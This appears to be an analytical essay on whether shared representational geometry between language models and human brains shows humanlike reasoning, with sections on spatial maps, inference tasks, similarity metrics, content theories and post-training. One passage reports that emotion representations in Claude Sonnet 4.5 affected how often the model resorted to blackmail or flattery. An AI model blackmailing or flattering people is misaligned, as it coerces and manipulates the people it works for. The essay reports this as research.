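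*GPSBench* tested 14 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Given coordinates, the models named the right country in 59% to 97% of cases but the right city in only 1% to 23%. GPT-5.1 calculated bearings between coordinates almost perfectly, so the weakness was in knowing where places are. Truong and colleagues didn't prompt the models to reason step by step, and all of the models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence of how well the best models of late 2026 would do.

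*KilometerVision* (2026) comes closer to testing whether a model builds a map. It gives a model a video of a long walk through a city and has it estimate the straight-line distance from start to end. The video shows only the longer route, so the model has to combine the turns and distances along the way, much as an animal does in path integration.

### From a decodable map to a correct answer

A probe on the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 predicted the locations of places with an R² of 0.91, yet a Llama-2 of the same size did worst on Fulman's trap questions. These results are compatible because a high R² across the whole world can't be used to predict success on pairs of places that differ by so little. Reno is only about 240 km further west than San Diego, while the typical error of the map decoded from the 7-billion-parameter version was 758 km. Decoding also worked well on the Manhattan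 route models, but they still failed when researchers forced detours.

Testing whether geometry predicts success requires measuring both in the same task. Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, did this with a non-spatial task. On each trial, the participant is given a nonsense word such as "baf" and answers "left" or "right". There are four words and two hidden contexts. When the context changes, the correct answer to every word reverses, but the participant is not told. A correct answer earns $25 or $5, depending on the word and the context, and a wrong answer earns nothing.

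After the answers reverse, a participant who has learned each word separately has to relearn all four. One who has inferred that there are two contexts needs only a single mistake to know that every answer has changed. The two can therefore be distinguished by their response to the next word that appears for the first time since the reversal.

Courellis and colleagues (2024) had used the same behavioural test while recording neurons in the human hippocampus. According to Zeng and Wang's summary, when people made the inference, the neurons represented the context in an abstract format, meaning that the change from one context to the other shifted their activity in roughly the same direction for every word. Before a word appeared, this pattern occurred mostly in sessions in which people made the inference. These recordings link the geometry to successful inference but can't show that the inference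 depends on it.

Zeng and Wang gave a text version of the task to 41 people and several language models. They classed a session as showing inference if accuracy on the test trials was significantly above chance. People met this standard much more often than models, and larger models met it more often than smaller ones. In the sessions that qualified, accuracy after a single mistake recovered to over 90% in people and about 80% in models. Zeng and Wang see the similar recovery as evidence of a shared mechanism, but much of it follows from how they selected the sessions. With 10 to 16 blocks of trials, a session qualified only if at least about three-quarters of the answers on test trials were correct.

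The geometric results are more informative. The researchers recorded the activity of 11 open-weight Llama and Qwen models just before each answer. They trained a decoder to tell the two contexts apart and tested whether a decoder trained on two of the words worked for the other two. A parallelism score measured how closely the direction of the shift between contexts matched across words, with 1 meaning identical directions.

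| Measure for context | Sessions without inference | Sessions with inference |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding accuracy | 0.788 | 0.862 |
| Accuracy on the other words | 0.754 | 0.850 |
| Parallelism | 0.407 | 0.495 |

All three measures were higher when the models made the inference, and the differences were clearest in the later layers. But the context could be decoded well above chance even in sessions without inference. Just before a word appeared, decoding accuracy was about 0.90 without inference and 0.93 with it, while parallelism rose from about 0.60 to 0.70. At that stage, the sessions differed more in how the context information was arranged than in whether it was present. The models also differed from the hippocampal recordings in having a clear context geometry before the word even when they failed to use it. Model size may explain part of the difference between sessions, because larger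 models also tended to have stronger context geometry.

Two interventions tested the link between inference and context geometry. When the researchers trained the models further on sequences from the task, the share of sessions with inference rose from 16.2% to 76.1%, and the context geometry became more regular. This shows that the two improve together, but not that one causes the other. In the second intervention, the researchers trained the models only to make the shifts in activity more parallel, not to predict the task's text. The share of sessions with inference rose to 43.2%, and accuracy on the first test trial rose from 0.45 to 0.63. The improvement was large when they adjusted the middle or later layers, but small and not statistically significant when they adjusted the early ones.

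The second intervention is the best evidence that abstract geometry helps a model make this inference. However, to align the shifts, the training had to use the context, response and outcome of each trial, so it also gave the models information about the task's structure. Models trained on ordinary task sequences still made the inference far more often than those trained directly on geometry.

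## What matching geometry implies about humanlike reasoning in systems trained on human text

When Zeng and Wang made the shifts in a language model's activity more parallel, the model made more inferences. This links geometry to reasoning within one system. To conclude that a language model thinks as people do because its representations match theirs, we would need three further assumptions. The match must be fine enough to include the distinctions reasoning depends on, both systems must use the matching representations, and they must use them in the same procedure. For the conclusion to matter for safety, that procedure must also survive further training and still work on problems unlike those in the training text.

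### What a shared geometry would predict

The inference is most plausible when a system learns something new. Suppose the later stage of a network learns to predict a property of towns from a weighted sum of the numbers in their vectors, with a penalty on large weights. Its prediction for a town x is

prediction(x) = k(x)·(K + λI)⁻¹y

Here y lists the known answers, K is the kernel for the towns with known answers, k(x) lists the similarities between those towns and x, I is the identity matrix, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The vectors enter the formula only through the kernel, so two systems that have the same kernel and learn by this rule will generalise identically from the same examples, including any mistakes.

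In the earlier example of four towns on a rectangle, networks A and B had the same geometry, and network C had the same layout stretched from north to south. Suppose each network learns that people in Ashby have a certain accent, coded as 1, but nothing about the other towns. If the penalty is tiny, each network's prediction for another town is that town's similarity to Ashby divided by Ashby's similarity to itself.

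| Town | Networks A and B | Network C |
|---|---|---|
| Barton (20 km south of Ashby) | 0.6 | −0.92 |
| Corley (40 km east of Ashby) | −0.6 | 0.92 |
| Denham (diagonally opposite) | −1 | −1 |

A and B extend the accent to Barton, while C extends it to Corley. If only the two northern towns, Ashby and Corley, have the accent, A and B make the same mistakes. Someone who knew A's geometry could have predicted B's mistakes without testing B.

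Two theoretical results support the inference more generally. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) treats representational similarity as similarity on the most demanding task, reconstructing the whole input. It proves that two systems similar in this sense are also similar on every task whose answer the input determines. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) comes closer to comparing procedures, because it compares circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a particular task. It measures how well a linear map can predict each circuit's representations from the other's, and proves that this sets upper and lower bounds on how far the two circuits share an interpretation.

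One of these results requires a match on everything in the input, and the other requires researchers to have already found circuits for the same task. An alignment score cannot establish either condition, and the comparisons between brains and language models described earlier meet neither.

### One map, several procedures

Networks A and B made the same errors partly because they learned by the same rule. A driver and a route-finding program could have the same road atlas but follow different rules. The driver always takes the road that points most directly at the destination, while the program adds up the lengths of the possible routes and picks the shortest. They choose the same roads on most journeys, but when the destination is across an estuary, the driver gets stuck at the shore while the program goes inland to a bridge. Comparing their atlases would not have revealed this difference.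 Trained networks and brains may differ in this way too, since band-like units seem to do the path integration in some networks that also have grid cells.

An alignment score also leaves out the order of events. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) points out that RSA has to treat one pattern of activity as the standard representation of an item, which hides how each representation's role changes during a computation.

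Two systems can also follow the same procedure with representations that look unrelated. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, give the example of homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on data without decrypting it. Decrypting the result of each step gives the same answer as performing that step on the original data. A system could in principle follow a person's reasoning step by step using encrypted representations, and no linear probe could read them. Homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, and Lampinen and colleagues suggest that such inefficiency may push brains and networks towards simpler formats.

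Hilary Putnam argued in the 1960s that creatures with very different bodies could share a mental state such as pain, an idea philosophers call multiple realisability. If the same is true of reasoning, a language model could reason as people do without having neurons or a brain's geometry. This helps the case that machines can think, but it also makes geometry a poor test, because neither a match nor a mismatch shows whether a model and a brain use the same procedure.

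A better test looks at the intermediate steps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses a three-year-old who succeeds at hierarchical equality, a task that involves judging whether two pairs of objects are either both matched or both mismatched. She could do this by deciding whether each pair matches and then comparing the two verdicts. If this computation explains her success, she has an internal state for each verdict. In a network, researchers can test for such states by patching the one suspected of encoding a verdict from one problem into another. Such methods can compare procedures even when the parts that carry them out differ. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly constant across training and model size, although different components carried it out.

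A map that a model doesn't use can't support an inference to humanlike reasoning, and earlier sections described models with such maps. But it is hard to show that a map is unused. Hu and colleagues note that when researchers remove attention heads from a network, later components can partly compensate. The removed heads may therefore have contributed a lot even if performance drops only slightly. Lampinen and colleagues describe the opposite problem, in which a strong edit to one feature overwhelms the others and makes the edited feature look like the only cause.

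### What a coarse match leaves out

Lampinen and colleagues describe a small network that learned to classify its inputs by two features. The easy feature required only a weighted sum of the inputs, while the hard one required a complicated nonlinear computation. The network classified new inputs perfectly by both, but in the layer just before the output, the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for only about 5%.

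This imbalance can make comparisons misleading. Under RSA, networks trained on both features looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy one, and very different from those trained only on the hard one. In another comparison, networks trained on several hard tasks resembled one another less than they resembled networks that were trained on easy tasks and couldn't do the hard ones.

CKA has a similar weakness. Suppose two networks each represent only two features. They share the easy feature, which has a variance of 50, but their hard features, each with a variance of 5, are unrelated. Their CKA is 50²/(50² + 5²) = 0.99, so we can't tell from an almost perfect score whether networks agree on hard cases.

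Lampinen and colleagues offer two explanations for the agreement researchers often find between systems. The systems may all represent the easiest features most strongly, or they may share real constraints on what they can compute efficiently. Language and vision models agree more on broad categories than on the overall arrangement, which fits the first explanation slightly better. This doesn't rule out the second, since shared constraints could also produce coarse agreement.

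The theorem about functional similarity guarantees that systems similar on a hard task are also similar on easier tasks derived from it, but it does not guarantee the reverse. For example, two systems that agree on every town's coordinates will also agree on its country, but systems that agree only on countries may disagree about which of two towns is further west. Questions like the one about Reno and San Diego depend on the coordinates.

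### Learning the world from people

People observe the world, form beliefs about it and write some of them down, and a language model learns from that text. If the model's representations match people's, both may have discovered the same structure, or the model may have copied what people discovered. Copying could explain the match because human minds produce both the text and the behaviour that researchers compare with the model.

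Agreement between people and a language model is weak evidence for a platonic endpoint, even when the score is high, because a model trained on human text would copy people anyway. Suppose, using invented figures, that a close match has a probability of 95% if capable systems converge and 90% if they don't. Finding a match then multiplies the odds in favour of convergence by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. For a model that had learned without any human input, the probability of a match without convergence might be only 20%, so finding one would multiply the odds by 4.75.

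A representation learned from human text may still be accurate. People know where towns are because they have been there or seen maps, and a model that combines millions of their accounts may encode more of this information than any one writer has. The model's reliance on human text weakens only the claim that any capable learner would have arrived at the same representation.

The common cause strengthens a different expectation, that the model will contain human concepts. Written language reflects how people sort feelings, colours and obligations, whether or not another kind of mind would sort them that way. Barenholtz found that static word embeddings could distinguish sentences about pain from closely matched sentences about things like fear or painless bodily sensations. A randomly chosen pain sentence scored higher than a randomly chosen control 85% to 88% of the time. The embeddings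 did about as well at recognising which of 12 emotions a character felt in stories that never named the emotion. Much of this structure is therefore already in people's vocabulary, so finding it in a model is not evidence that the model feels anything.

Humanlike content can also affect what a model does. Barenholtz describes work by Sofroniew and colleagues on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which representations of emotions influenced how often the model resorted to blackmail or flattery. We should therefore expect models to have humanlike content on subjects that the training text covers well, and some of that content to affect their behavior. We have less reason to expect this for problems that nobody has written about.

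### Separating a common world from a common source

Shared errors can help distinguish copying from independent discovery. Suppose the true east–west positions of a set of towns have a variance of 100, and people's beliefs about these positions share a distortion with a variance of 1. A text-trained model inherits the distortion and adds unrelated errors, also with a variance of 1. Another model learns from satellite images and is equally inaccurate, but its errors are unrelated to people's.

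| Model | Correlation with people's positions | Correlation with people's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on human text | 0.995 | 0.71 |
| Trained on satellite images | 0.985 | 0 |

The overall correlations are almost the same because the true positions dominate both. The difference appears only after the researcher subtracts the truth.

However, models and people could also make the same errors because both have limited capacity. People line up and straighten even meaningless shapes when they reproduce them from memory, so a network might develop the same distortions without any human influence. To test this, a researcher could invent an island and generate one set of descriptions from its true map and another from a map with typical human distortions. If a model trained on the accurate descriptions still distorts the island as people would, the cause must be in the model. If only the model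 trained on the distorted descriptions does so, it has copied the distortion from them.

Researchers haven't yet made a clean comparison of this kind with people. Koepke and colleagues came fairly close when they compared language models with DINOv2, which learns from images without captions. But people took and selected those images. For a stronger test, researchers could train a model on a robot's movements and unedited video from its camera, without captions or labels, and compare the model's map with brain recordings from rats. Rats don't read, so agreement couldn't come from human text. This would test the platonic hypothesis but provide little evidence about whether a language model reasons like a person.

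### What fixes a representation's content

Calling a pattern of activity a map of Nevada assumes that it is about Nevada. In July 2026, Landau and Keren argued in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that alignment between models can't establish what the models represent. They start from the philosopher Jerry Fodor's disjunction problem. Suppose a brain state occurs when someone sees a dog, and also when they see a horse in bad light. If the state represents whatever causes it, it represents "dog, or horse in bad light", so the person who takes the horse for a dog has made no mistake. A theory of representation has to explain how mistakes are possible.

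The same problem arises with a language model's vector for Reno. The vector is related to the town, the word "Reno" and what people write about the town. A kernel gives the same numbers whichever of these the vector represents.

Teleosemantic theories, which Landau and Keren associate especially with Ruth Millikan, tie content to function. On the classical version, a state represents dogs if it evolved to help the animal respond to dogs. This allows for mistakes, because a state can fail at its function. But it also makes content depend on history. In Donald Davidson's Swampman thought experiment, lightning strikes a swamp and happens to create an exact copy of a person. The copy's brain has the same activity as the original's, but no evolutionary history to give that activity a function. On Nicholas Shea's theory, functions can also come from learning. Swampman's states would start without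 settled content but could acquire it through successful interaction with the world. Language models could acquire content in the same way.

According to functional theories, what a state represents depends on the job it does. Next-word training rewards a model for predicting what people write, so if most writers mistakenly put Reno east of San Diego, a state that helps the model repeat the mistake is doing its job. That state may then represent where people say Reno is rather than where it is. Later training that rewards correct answers would give the state a different job, so its content could change even if its geometry stayed the same.

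Landau and Keren's argument is strongest against the claim that models are recovering the structure of reality. They accept a more modest version of the hypothesis as possible, in which models converge on a shared statistical model of whatever produces their data. Their use of Gröger and colleagues' calibration results is less convincing, because larger models getting higher scores by chance is a statistical problem, and the disjunction problem would remain even with a perfect score.

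Structural accounts of content hold that internal states represent things, such as a set of places, partly because the relations between the states mirror the relations between the things. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, considers this as a reply to a thought experiment by Bender and Koller. In it, an octopus taps an underwater telegraph cable between two islands and learns the patterns in the messages so well that it can impersonate one of the islanders. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus has no idea what a coconut is, because it has only encountered signals. On a structural account, the octopus may not need direct contact with coconuts to represent them if relations inside it mirror relations among things on the islands.

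Williams warns that correspondences are easy to find, since almost any complicated system corresponds to many things under some mapping. A correspondence counts only if the system uses it. Williams quotes three conditions from Lee and Calder: the system undertakes a task, the outcome depends on a component that resembles things relevant to the task, and success depends on how close the resemblance is. Place cells may meet these conditions, because in several models of route planning, the rat's hippocampus uses the relations between the cells to find a short path. The editing experiments on transformers trained on routes are evidence that those transformers meet the second condition. Researchers could test the third by gradually distorting a model's map and checking whether its routes get steadily worse.

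Williams also raises a version of the common-cause problem. A model's activity may correspond to geography only because it corresponds to patterns in text, which correspond to geography. Those patterns might explain the model's success better than the places do. Williams still considers it possible that text-trained models represent the world. The best evidence would come from tasks where the text is misleading and success depends on the world, such as giving directions that a traveller then follows.

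### Imitation as a safety measure

Some safety proposals try to keep AI systems humanlike. One is *Cognitive Emulation* (2023), from the AI safety company Conjecture. If one of its systems played chess well, Conjecture would want it to do so for the same reasons a person does. The system is meant to reproduce the steps of human thought without simulating neurons. As a test of success, Conjecture proposes that emulations should be able to replace the people in any scheme without drastically changing how the scheme behaves. Conjecture hopes such systems would stay near human ability and fail in familiar ways.

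Conjecture doesn't say that ordinary language models meet this standard. Its *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and a Humanist Future of AI* describes AI cognition as "very different from, and inscrutable to, humans". The company plans to build larger systems from short, readable programs that call on a language model for particular steps. One inspiration was Voyager, a system in which GPT-4 played Minecraft by writing small pieces of code that later pieces could reuse. People can inspect the code, but they can't see how the language model carries out each step, so it still matters whether the model's reasoning in those steps is humanlike.

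The proposal needs humanlike procedures that persist under further training and on new problems. Matching geometry doesn't provide them, because the driver and the route-finding program could pass the replacement test on every ordinary journey and fail it at the estuary. Commenters on the forum LessWrong raised other objections to *Cognitive Emulation*. One asked whether making systems safe for the same reasons people are safe would require knowing those reasons. Others asked for a concrete research plan, or pointed out that many fast copies of a humanlike system could together exceed human ability. Conjecture concedes that human thinking isn't inherently safe, and relies on our long experience of its limits.

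Other proposals need only humanlike behaviour. Cohen and Hutter (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed a learner that underestimates the probability of each action its human demonstrator might take and asks for help with the remaining probability. For example, suppose it considers two models of the demonstrator plausible, one giving a left turn a probability of 0.7 and a right turn 0.3, and the other giving each 0.5. The learner takes the lower figure for each action, so it turns left with probability 0.5, turns right with probability 0.3 and asks the demonstrator with probability 0.2. They prove that if an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in control throughout, its probability under the learner also has an upper limit.

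This guarantee doesn't require a shared geometry or procedure. But it depends on a demonstrator who can answer when the learner is unsure, and ordinary language-model training doesn't provide one for unfamiliar problems. The guarantee also applies to a system whose goal remains imitation.

Researchers disagree about how far imitation limits ability. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) sees no reason to expect a purely imitative model to exceed the people it imitates, and treats this as a drawback. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that imitation can lead to superhuman ability, because developers train models on nearly all available writing rather than one person's. Models can also use tools, search far more possibilities than a person can, and exchange information quickly among millions of copies. The two positions are partly compatible, since a system could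 imitate each human skill at a human level and still outperform any individual by combining them.

### Reinforcement learning after imitation

Developers usually train language models further with reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that people or automatic checks approve. A check on the final answer to a mathematics problem rewards a correct answer however the model reached it. The model may keep humanlike methods because it started with them, but the reward does not favor them.

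Reinforcement learning can leave the geometry almost unchanged. *PRISM* (2026) compared three models before and after this training, and CKA stayed above 0.998 in every layer for all three kinds of input tested. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports a score of 0.94 on a version of CKA that focuses on near neighbours. Training on example answers instead produced similar performance on the new task but changed the geometry much more.

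Chan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?*, found that reinforcement learning with checkable answers preserved a model's overall geometry but rearranged its local neighbourhoods. They then trained each original model and its reasoning version as text encoders, using the same method for both. The average scores of each pair differed by less than 0.7 points on each of three benchmarks. Chan and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning changes how a model moves through its existing representation space more than it changes the space itself.

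These results make it hard to infer reasoning from geometry, because reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model's problem solving while a score for its overall geometry may barely change. The model may also have changed in ways that CKA doesn't detect, since CKA can miss weak but important features. The comparisons also use the same text for the original and trained models, but a reasoning model writes its own long solutions, which produce activity the original model might never have.

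Models' behaviour does become less humanlike with further training. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, assembled nearly 26 million responses from about 208,000 participants in psychology experiments and measured how much probability each model gave to those responses. Models with further training nearly always predicted people worse than the base models they came from. The average gap was 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for reasoning models. These gaps are small, but the one for instruction training grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even as the base models got better at predicting people. The gap was largest in experiments on reasoning and language. Further training also made the models' answers more predictable, but this couldn't fully explain the gap.

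The effect depends on the task. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) compared 120 pairs of models, each a base model and a version with further training, on 10,050 human decisions in games with several rounds, such as bargaining. The base models predicted the decisions better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. But the models with further training did better on single-round games, choices between lotteries, and the first round of the longer games. Shapira and colleagues explain that further training favours the choices people ought to make, which are a good guide to simple decisions but a poor one once players start to retaliate or return favours.

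Predicting people's choices is different from choosing as they do, as Shapira and colleagues also note. A base model might predict a bluff without going through the reasoning behind it. The studies also measured geometry and behaviour in different sets of models, so they don't show directly that behaviour can become less humanlike while geometry stays fixed.

Further training to match human behaviour can also make a model more humanlike. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur, a model tuned on responses from an earlier collection of psychology experiments. It predicted people better on tasks it hadn't been trained on, by an average of 0.28 standard deviations. But Centaur was trained to match people's responses, so a developer who needed humanlike reasoning would still have to test the steps that produced its answers.
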